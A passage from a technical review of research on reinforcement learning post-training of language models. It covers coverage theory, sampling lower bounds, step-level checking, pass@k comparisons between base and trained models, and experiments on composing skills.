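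The claim that this condition is necessary is weaker when a question has several correct responses, because the model may find one that the target policy would not have given. For tasks in which only the final answer counts, Chen and colleagues describe a less demanding condition that compares the probabilities of final answers and ignores the reasoning before them. They also say that nobody yet knows the minimal conditions under which reinforcement learning, as opposed to best-of-N, succeeds.

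If the training data covers a task, a model that covers the data well can cover the task too. For example, suppose the data distribution gives a correct response 10% of the time, and the model fails to cover 1% of that distribution at level N/10. Best-of-N then fails on roughly 10% of the task. Chen and colleagues assume that the data covers the task, since predicting the data is otherwise unlikely to produce a model that does. Under that assumption, they prove that ordinary next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, even when prediction error, as usually measured, is high. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, this error kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

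In one of their examples, an event is so rare that it never occurs in the training sample. A model that fits the sample exactly gives the event a probability of zero, which makes the average prediction error infinite. The coverage profile barely changes, because the event is so rare. The model can still do well on typical questions, but the omission matters for novelty, because a valuable strategy could be just as rare, and a model with a good coverage profile could still give it a probability of zero.

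### A lower bound on the number of model calls

A search uses calls to the model to produce candidates and reward queries to score them. Reward queries can be the scarcer resource, for example when a person or a slow proof checker does the scoring. Algorithms that deliberately seek informative responses can need few reward queries. The number that one known method needs is independent of coverage and grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of features that describe a response and ε is the permitted shortfall from the best policy.

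Foster and colleagues prove that no such method can economise on model calls in the same way. In simplified form, the number of calls must be at least about

min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}

unless the algorithm asks for the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses. The simplification assumes many features, at least 1/β³ when R_max = 1. The exact theorem has 1/(2β) in the exponent, which makes a large difference. With β = 0.04, the second term is then about 270,000 and not 72 billion.

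The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden response that earns a reward of 1. Every other response earns 0, and its features give no information about the hidden one. The base model very rarely produces the hidden response. Changing the model's weights can make that response more likely, but only if the change is in almost the right direction in a d-dimensional space, and finding such a direction takes a number of guesses that grows exponentially with d. Otherwise, an algorithm has to keep drawing from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C_cov draws.

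Foster and colleagues also construct an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It draws many responses from the base model but queries the reward only when two responses differ in a way that its earlier queries do not cover. It then fits a reward model and uses that model to filter further draws. The number of reward queries stays small, while the number of model calls grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. In this setting, coverage is therefore necessary and, given enough computing power, sufficient.

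### When the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that an algorithm can access the model only through a "sampling oracle". The algorithm submits a prompt and a setting of the weights, and receives one sampled response with its features. It knows nothing about the features of responses it has not yet sampled. This describes most reinforcement learning on language models fairly well, but an agent may have other sources of candidate responses, such as a symbolic solver, a search through short programs or a hint from a person. An agent that is told the hidden response in the proof can confirm it with one reward query. Access to the model's exact probabilities might also help, but Foster and colleagues leave open how much.

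They also assume a "linear softmax" policy. Each response has a fixed list of d features, and training can change only the weights on those features:

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β)

Here φ(x, y) is the list of features, θ is the list of weights, and the angle brackets mean that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. This is like training only the last layer of a neural network. Real training usually changes the other layers too, which can alter the features. Foster and colleagues think the lower bound is relevant beyond the linear case, but their guarantee for SpannerSampling does not extend beyond it. It is still unclear how to design an equally efficient method for realistic networks.

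The bound is also a worst-case result. It shows that every algorithm of this kind has hard problems, but not that any particular problem is one of them. In the hidden-response problem, failed attempts give no clue about the successful one. But a programmer who reads an error message, or a model that has practised on easier versions of a task, often has such a clue.

### Checking each step

The most important way to get past the bound is to score partial solutions. Suppose a task takes four steps, and the base model gets each step right with probability 0.1 if the previous steps were right. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.1⁴, so an agent that learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs 10,000 attempts on average. If a checker can confirm each step, the agent can try first steps until one passes, keep it, and do the same for each later step. Each step takes 10 tries on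 average, so the whole task takes an average of 40 single-step tries.

| Steps | Chance of getting each step right | Average number of complete attempts | Average number of tries with a check at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 10,000 | 40 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 billion | 100 |
| 20 | 10% | 10²⁰ | 200 |
| 50 | 50% | About 10¹⁵ | 100 |

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a general version of this result. For a response with L steps and m options at each step, the number of reward queries needed in the worst case grows with m^L if the reward depends only on the complete response. If the learner can check the response after each step, the number grows only with L × m. Four steps with ten options each give the same 10,000 and 40, apart from factors that depend on the required accuracy and on how clearly the model's features separate right steps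 from wrong ones.

A better base model reduces the number of queries needed to learn from complete responses, but only on questions where it already has some chance of success. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu measure this with the "likelihood quantile". In the example with 100 questions, a learner that may fail on 20% of them must master questions that the base model gets right once in a thousand attempts. To reduce failures to 5%, it must also master questions that the base model gets right once in a million. It then needs about a thousand times as many queries, in line with the fall in probability.

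The resulting limit is called the base model barrier, and provably no method of pre-training avoids it in the worst case. With too few training examples, a model does no better than random guessing on some fraction of the questions. With many more examples, ordinary pre-training already brings the error down to about that fraction. Training with rewards for complete responses therefore has either almost nothing to build on or little left to improve. In a simulation, questions that the model had almost no chance of answering correctly at the start stayed that way under such rewards, while rewards for each step raised its chances.

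These theorems also assume that features are fixed, that each question has exactly one correct response, and that the step checker never errs. Search can remain efficient even if the checker makes occasional random errors. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step has a 10% chance of being right, and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad steps. About 82% of runs would contain an accepted mistake. If a final test catches the mistake and the agent starts again, it needs only about 1,000 single-step tries in total, compared with 10²⁰ complete attempts without a step checker. A checker that systematically accepts the same wrong idea would do much more damage, because the agent would repeat the mistake after every restart.

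Foster and colleagues reach a related result without a step checker. They replace the coverage coefficient for complete responses with one for single steps, which is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any next step after any partial response. In the four-step example, the coefficient is 10,000 for the complete response and 10 for a single step. Their multi-turn algorithm receives rewards only for complete responses, but the number of model calls it needs grows as a power of the smaller coefficient.

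The result also assumes that the algorithm can return to any earlier point in a response and continue from there, and that the best policy is a linear softmax at every step. A "step" can be a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof. The second assumption replaces the checker, because it lets the algorithm estimate the value of a partial response from the rewards of complete ones. It is a strong assumption, and it can fail even if the reward is a linear function of the features. Foster and colleagues present the algorithm as a proof of concept.

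### Changing a model's starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (August 2026) tested the role of the base model by altering it. The task was to produce the exact film quotation that compares life to a box of chocolates. They made two altered copies of each of four language models. They trained one copy on film quotations, 20% of which were the target, to make the target more probable, and trained the other to avoid it. They then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for producing the quotation and deducting for extra text.

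The table gives the probability of the quotation before and after reinforcement learning, estimated from 10,000 samples.

| Model | Probability raised beforehand | Unaltered | Probability lowered beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
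| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

All five models that started at 0.00% stayed there, including the unaltered Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four. That model reached 100% after the researchers raised its starting probability, so it was able to learn the quotation. Results from models with low but nonzero starting probabilities suggest that the outcome depends on how many samples training draws. Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.52%, made no visible progress for about 40 training steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely", but their own figures show a rise from 0.48% to 10%, about twentyfold.

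They tried to fix this with a "dense" reward, which gives partial credit. For the quotation, they gave more reward the fewer single-character changes it took to turn the model's output into the target. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from 0.48% to 48.8%, but Qwen2-1.5B's only from 0.31% to 7.0%. However, a near miss earns almost the full reward, which is probably why the copy of Qwen3-1.7B with a raised starting probability produced the exact quotation less often than with the all-or-nothing reward. The corresponding copy of Qwen3-8B reached 100% with either reward.

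The remedy worked much better on a competition mathematics problem. The task was to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors, so the solutions lie on two lines, which contain 67 and 51 such pairs. Both lines pass through the origin, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. A second language model scored each attempt on five milestones, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the duplicate. Later milestones were worth more, so that the first model would not stop at the easy ones.

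| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Probability raised beforehand | Unaltered | Probability lowered beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.92% | 0.00% |
| After, with reward for the final answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0.00% |
| After, with partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0.00% |

The copy of the model trained to avoid the answer never gave it, but when partial credit was available, its average reward rose to about 0.6. A response receives that reward for completing all five milestones, or for answering 118, which is the result if the duplicate is forgotten. The model seems to have relearned much of the method but not the last step.

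Clay and colleagues show that partial credit can make a rare success common, which is narrower than their conclusion that good partial rewards can teach behaviours with "vanishing support" in the base model. The unaltered model already solved the mathematics problem in 3.92% of attempts, so 100 attempts would have produced at least one correct answer about 98% of the time. Wherever the measured starting probability was zero, partial credit did not produce the full target either. The researchers also trained and tested the model on the same single problem. They needed to know the solution to choose the milestones, so the experiment does not show that an agent can find a solution whose intermediate stages nobody knows how to recognise.

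### Adding coverage with a few examples

Developers can also improve the starting point. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) trained three small models on two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but solved none of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. They therefore knew every step but lacked coverage of the complete solution. After reinforcement learning, two of the three models still solved none of the problems.

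Only 100 worked examples of combined operations raised Qwen3-1.7B's first-attempt success rate from 0% to 6.4% before any reinforcement learning, and to 45.2% after it. With 300 examples, the rate was 75.1% before reinforcement learning and 98.8% after. Giving the model a few examples was far more efficient than waiting for it to find a combination by chance.

The third model, Gemma-3-1B, also scored zero on the test problems, but reinforcement learning raised its score to 47.6% without any of these examples. Qu found in the training records that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six once, that is about one success in 21,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning can therefore work even when a model's initial success rate is too low for a test to detect.

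### The cost of an unlikely policy

These theorems imply that a policy becomes harder to find as its probability under the base model falls, but impossible to find only when that probability is exactly zero. As the earlier comparison of the senses of "new" implies, this difficulty has no fixed relation to whether the policy appeared in the training data. The theory therefore supports the claim that agents draw on what training made likely, but not the stronger claim that they can only repeat what was in their training data.

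Some solutions would take too long to find by repeated attempts. At a million complete attempts per second, a 20-step solution with a 10% chance at each step would take about three million years to find. But small improvements in the base model multiply over the steps. If better pre-training raises the chance per step to 20%, the same search takes about three years. At 50%, it takes about a second. Checking partial progress also shortens the search, and program-evolution systems use graded scores for this purpose. A policy that is out of reach for one model and one scoring method may be easy to find with a somewhat better model, or with the same model and a more informative score.

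## Does reinforcement learning solve problems that the base model could not?

Coverage theory predicts that reinforcement learning will struggle with problems that the base model almost never solves. Researchers can test this by letting the base model and the trained model each attempt the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, then comparing which problems they solve. Most of these tests use mathematics or programming problems that a model answers in a single response, without tools.

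### Base models catch up over many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained with RLVR. For mathematics, it used LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. Most of the RLVR versions were trained on two standard sets of mathematics problems and rewarded only for a correct final answer. The comparison also covered programming, and mathematics problems that included pictures.

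The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and measured its progress on 2,000 training problems and 821 similar problems kept out of training.

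| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Held-back problems, 1 attempt | Held-back problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt and still leave it solving fewer problems given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of attempts. Training raises the rate to 60% on 80 of the problems but lowers it to 0.01% on the other 20. First-attempt success rises from 5% to 48%, while the number of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from nearly 100 to about 80.

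The trained models also solved few problems that the base models had missed. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, the 7B base model solved 23, and the trained version solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues calculated how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, and found them about as likely as the answers the base model tends to give.

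They conclude that the base model already contains all of the trained model's reasoning and sets an upper limit on it. Their evidence is a little weaker than this conclusion. They compared six RLVR methods on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts per problem (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The differences amount to at most six problems, so they are weak evidence that training expanded what the model can solve, but the base model does not always score higher.

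### Do lucky answers explain the result?

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, which matters on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses has about a 64% chance of including the correct answer.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and the chain of thought (CoT) is correct and complete. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with DAPO, an RLVR method. They had too many solutions to check by hand, so they used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each one several times.

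The base model caught up with the trained model by the ordinary measure, and sometimes overtook it. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is especially useful because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The gap was much smaller on MATH500 and on AMC23, another competition set, because the base model found correct solutions within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

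Luck probably explains part of the AIME result, but not the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues had read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for 5 of 6 in AIME 2024, excluding one unclear case. Base models also caught up in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck. The stricter measure also rejects incomplete reasoning, so some of the remaining gap may come from base models skipping steps in otherwise correct solutions.

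Wen and colleagues also prove that training can improve reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning. Sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 30% of the time, so the average reward is 0.42. Sound attempts earn more than this on average, so training makes them more common. The proof assumes that the base model already produces some sound attempts, so it does not show that training creates reasoning the base model lacked.

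### Counting the problems gained and lost

Average scores can hide changes in which problems a model solves. In one test of 50 language problems, a base model and its trained version each solved 12, but only 10 of these were the same. In the October 2026 version of their study, Wu and colleagues therefore sorted problems into four groups: "preserved" (solved by both models), "gained" (solved only by the trained model), "lost" (solved only by the base model), and those solved by neither.

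Models with up to 7B parameters usually made 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem, and 14B models made 4,096. In most other subjects, they made 2,048 and 1,024 attempts respectively. The OLMo model in the table attempted only mathematics problems, 256 times each.

| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
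| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Chance accounts for some of the changes, because a model may solve a very hard problem in one round of sampling and miss it in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it could easily explain 16 gains against 23 losses but could not explain 48 against 175.

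NVIDIA designed ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning") to train models to solve problems that their base models could not. It trains a model for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the developers report a lasting expansion in what the model can solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others. Wu and colleagues tested this claim with Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that includes tasks the developers had singled out as hard for the base model.

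On many of these puzzles, ProRL made the model much more reliable but did not enable it to solve problems that the base model could not. One task is to colour the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. On the hard version, first-attempt success rose from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. An earlier version of the trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v1, kept an advantage over the base model on three tasks up to the largest number of attempts tested.

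| Task | Attempts | Base model | ProRL-1.5B-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a network of 20 points | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Finding the rule that transforms a row of digits (arc_1d) | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| A planning puzzle (boxnet) | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |

The colouring result may not hold with more attempts, since the base model's score rose from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 90% at 4,096. Boxnet gives better evidence of expansion, because ProRL's lead there grew from 11 percentage points at 1,024 attempts to almost 15 at 16,384. Some of that lead may come from formatting, since ProRL had practised on Reasoning Gym and learned the required answer format. Wu and colleagues accepted other formats to reduce this effect, but they still list formatting as a possible cause, along with better coordination of skills that the base model already had.

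On other tasks, the base model overtook ProRL when both were given more attempts. In a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL raised first-attempt success from 4% to 28%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model had solved 40% of the problems and ProRL 30%. The developers' claim is therefore compatible with the overall counts, because ProRL extended what the model could do on a few tasks while reducing the total number of problems it could solve.

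### What 64 failures can prove

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a smaller comparison with 30 problems and 64 attempts at each. The base model solved 20 problems, and the trained model solved 19, including none of the 10 that the base model had failed to solve. The team took this as a reason to cancel a longer training run, though they had not tried a recipe like ProRL.

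As explained earlier, repeated failures only limit how high a model's success rate can be. After n independent failures, the highest rate s that is still compatible with them at 95% confidence is

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

A model with a 4.6% success rate would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. It would also succeed at least once in 53% of training groups of 16 attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning could learn from the problem. Wen and colleagues labelled a training question "hard" if the base model failed it 64 times, so the base model may have been able to solve some of their hard questions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes the same point about groups of eight, since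 a model with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row about 66% of the time.

The same limit can hide progress. If training raised the success rate on a problem from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, both models would probably fail all 64 attempts, and the test would show no change. To show that a problem is newly within reach, researchers need enough attempts to set a low upper bound on the base model's success rate and to show that the trained model's rate is much higher.

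### Why training loses problems

In the ideal form of RLVR described earlier, training never makes a correct answer less likely, so the model should still be able to solve every problem it could solve before. Real training differs partly because the model uses the same weights for every problem. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which problems share solution strategies. Once each strategy works well on only some problems, any update that raises average first-attempt success must lower success on at least one problem. For example, if algebra works more often than drawing a diagram, training may favour algebra everywhere, including on the few problems that need a diagram.

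Limited sampling is another reason that training can make some correct answers less likely. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate how one training update changes the total probability of correct answers. Sampled answers never lower this total, but unsampled ones can, because a rare correct solution may lose probability when training reinforces a more common one. This effect shrinks as the model samples more answers. In a simulation with 10,000 correct options among 128,000, some correct options lost probability when the samples were small, but none did when they were very large.

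*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses forgetting to explain why studies disagree. The researchers first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. When they concentrated on the rare digits, coverage rose at first but later fell as the network forgot the common ones. Language models showed a similar trade-off. Hard problems expanded coverage most, but long training on them damaged performance on easier ones.

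On this account, expansion is easier to see in unfamiliar subjects, where the model has little to forget. The counts for ProRL-1.5B-v2 only partly fit this explanation. As it predicts, the model gained more problems outside mathematics (39) than within it (9), but it also lost more outside mathematics (113) than within it (62). Nguyen and colleagues found that the trained language models' internal features had hardly changed, which gives some support to the coverage theorems' assumption that features are fixed.

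Further training does not have to reduce coverage. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one with DAPO and the other by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Across five of the six test sets, the supervised copy gained 97 problems and lost 46, while the DAPO copy gained 45 and lost 110. On the sixth, AIME 2024, the DAPO copy solved 20 problems and the supervised copy solved 19.

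DAPO often did better than supervised fine-tuning with few attempts. On Minerva, it solved 40.8% of problems on the first attempt, against 36.0% for supervised fine-tuning, but after 256 attempts it had solved 55.2% against 66.9%. Supervised fine-tuning learns from worked solutions, which can contain steps that the model would rarely have produced itself, whereas RLVR learns only from the model's own attempts. Yue and colleagues found a similar contrast between RLVR and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions. The distilled model outperformed its base model however many attempts they allowed.

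### Making an unsolved problem useful for training

As the software-repair example showed, a group of attempts that all fail gives no training signal. The reason is clear from GRPO, a widely used method that gives each attempt in a group an "advantage", which determines how strongly training promotes or suppresses it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

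Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, which gives an advantage of 2.65 for the successful attempt and −0.38 for each failure. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The rewards don't indicate which failure came closest. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that three other methods have the same limitation.

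If the success rate is p and each group has G attempts, the probability that a group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 0.8%. That chance rises to 7.7% at a success rate of 1%, and to 57% at 10%. A small improvement on a nearly impossible problem can therefore make the problem far more useful for training.

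The simplest way to get more successes is to make more attempts. ProRL used 16 attempts per problem and stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. Liu and colleagues continued from that point with 512, and the model's mathematics scores rose again. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 512. The result suggests that some apparent limits come from too little sampling, but higher average scores alone do not show that the model can solve problems it could not solve before.

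A curriculum, which chooses training problems by difficulty, can also help, because practice on easier problems may improve skills that harder ones need and so lead to the first successes on them. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) used this approach without a teacher, adding tasks once the model began to succeed on them.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues combined a curriculum with a small amount of teaching. They trained five models with 7B or 8B parameters in three rounds. In each round, they sampled up to 256 solutions to every training problem to measure its difficulty. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, and the model learned to imitate them. Finally, they trained the model with GRPO on a range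 of problems chosen so that enough of its attempts would succeed.

Averaged over the five models and three mathematics tests, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues also report that the total number of unsolved problems across the five models fell from 538 to 350. The models solved 226 of the original 538, which implies that they no longer solved 38 problems that they had solved before.

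This is the strongest evidence here of a broad expansion, but it has several weaknesses. The counts do not fully match the percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the count is 86. Some of the base models also scored surprisingly badly. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to judge mathematical reasoning, solved no AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and 16.7% within 256 attempts. An older DeepSeek model with 1.5B weights succeeded in 31% of single attempts in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

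A tight limit on answer length could explain such low scores, and training may then have taught the models to finish within it. But even without the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B, which also scored zero on its first attempts at AIME 2024, the average gain is 8.7 points, compared with an average loss of 6.3 points for ordinary RLVR.

The method also combines reinforcement learning with a teacher's examples. Cai and colleagues did not report results for the examples alone, so the contribution of each part is unclear. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) also reports that teacher guidance can make previously unsolvable problems useful for RLVR. Both results fit Qu's finding that a few worked examples can supply missing coverage.

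### Do the results apply to frontier models?

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Wen and colleagues note that most RLVR studies stop at 32B because larger experiments cost too much. Wu and colleagues count a net loss of 127 problems for ProRL-1.5B-v2, but only 15 and 7 for the two 14B models. The training recipes also differ, and the 14B models made half as many attempts, so size may not explain the smaller losses. Some of the tests were also too easy to reveal much expansion. For example, both 14B base models solved all 30 AIME 2025 problems within 4,096 attempts.

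The small experiments probably underestimate what large-scale training can achieve. Yue and colleagues used eight attempts per problem and 450 training steps in the run described above. A developer with much more computing power can sample more attempts, use more varied problems and start from a base model that succeeds more often.

Large models could still lose coverage for the same reasons, because they also share weights across problems and learn from limited samples. Measuring the net effect on coverage would require thousands of attempts from the same model before and after reinforcement learning, on problems hard enough to leave room for improvement. Outsiders usually cannot do this for closed models because they have no access to the earlier version.

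Single-answer tests also leave out much of what current agents do. Yue and colleagues suggest that a model that acts over many turns and learns from the results could gain experience that pre-training did not provide.

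## Does combining skills or using tools over many steps extend what a model can do?

An agent can do something new by combining steps it already knows. For example, it may be the first to read a spreadsheet, convert a date, look up a postcode and draw a map in a particular order for a particular purpose. The number of possible chains of steps grows exponentially with their length, so *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) calls it infeasible to learn each one from scratch. With 100 skills, there are 10 billion five-step chains. No training set could contain them all, so a useful chain may well be absent from the training data and even from the record of human work. Finding one would be what Boden calls combinational creativity.

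A model that can perform individual steps cannot always combine them. The models that Qu trained could perform either of two operations almost perfectly, but at first they solved no test problem that needed both. Other researchers have tested which kinds of training enable models to combine skills.

### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that transform strings. For example, if f doubles every letter and g reverses the string, applying f and then g turns "ab" into "bbaa". They first taught a model the individual functions through ordinary next-token training. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine functions when the training problems used two functions, but training on single functions only made it better at single functions. The model trained on two-function problems could also solve pairs it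 had never practised together and combinations of more than two functions. This ability carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains.

The model must have solved some two-function problems by chance early on to earn any reward. It then learned to combine functions in general, which made many chains it had never tried likely to succeed. Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic pass@k results hold only for tasks the base model already does well on when given many attempts.

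Experiments with mathematics problems show a similar pattern. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that were trained on two skills separately, without any problems that combined them. They often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill but mostly failed on problems that required both. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems into one, so that the model needs the first answer to solve the second. Models trained on these pairs were then tested on chains of three problems, alongside models trained on the original single problems. Accuracy was 69% against 40% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 78% against 58% for one with 30 billion. Models trained on single problems could already solve many of the chains, so the gain is mainly in reliability.

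A model therefore seems to need practice at combining skills, though not at every combination. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that practicing only those skills may not be enough for combined tasks. It recommends training tool-using agents on whole multi-step runs, because an agent that can make each tool call separately may still fail to use the result of one call to choose the next.

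However, a model can learn to solve longer problems without finding a new method. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to do arithmetic with scrambled number names. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version of the model learned to work forwards, another backwards and a third both ways, on problems of two to five steps. All three then received reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. The forwards version levelled off at about 60% and the backwards version at about 50%. The version that knew both methods exceeded 95%, because it learned which method suited which problem.

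Neither single-method version discovered the other method, even though doing so would have earned more reward. The experiment used only eight attempts per problem in each training group, so it does not show that a larger search would also fail.

### When a component skill is missing

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested whether a model must have both component skills beforehand. They used biographies of invented people, so the model could not have learned the facts in pre-training. One skill was recalling facts learned in training, and the other was reading new facts from a supplied text. A combined question requires both skills. For example, to find the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor, the model might have to read who the editor is and recall the rest.

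The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on combined questions after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. A "path" is a sequence of relations, such as editor, then partner, then occupation.

| Fine-tuning data | Familiar paths | New paths through familiar relations | Paths with a relation absent from the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
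| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Cheng and colleagues then applied the same reinforcement learning, on 12,800 combined questions, to several versions of the model. The version that had learned both skills separately nearly doubled its accuracy on all three kinds of path. Versions that had learned only one skill improved much less. Other versions, which had seen a tenth or a fifth of the combined data, started with about the same accuracy as the two-skill version but gained almost nothing. Whether a version had learned the component skills therefore predicted the benefit of reinforcement learning better than its starting accuracy.

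After reinforcement learning, the two-skill version also got further before its first mistake. Before, that mistake typically came 18.5% of the way along the path, usually in reading the supplied text. Afterwards, it came 71.8% of the way along and was usually a failure to recall a fact. The model had become much better at getting from one source of information to the other.

With up to 512 attempts per question, the two-skill version never caught up with its copy trained by reinforcement learning. The version trained directly on combined questions caught up with its own such copy within about 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates a mechanism that was "functionally absent" before. That is too strong, because the two-skill version could already answer between 24% and 35% of the combined questions before reinforcement learning. The result is better evidence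 that reinforcement learning extended an ability the model already showed occasionally to questions it had almost always failed.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result in a setting where the researchers knew the whole pre-training distribution and could check every step. A network first learned to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time, then trained with a reward only for a correct final answer. After this second stage, it solved held-out problems that the pre-trained network rarely solved even with far more attempts.

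### Unseen expressions in Countdown

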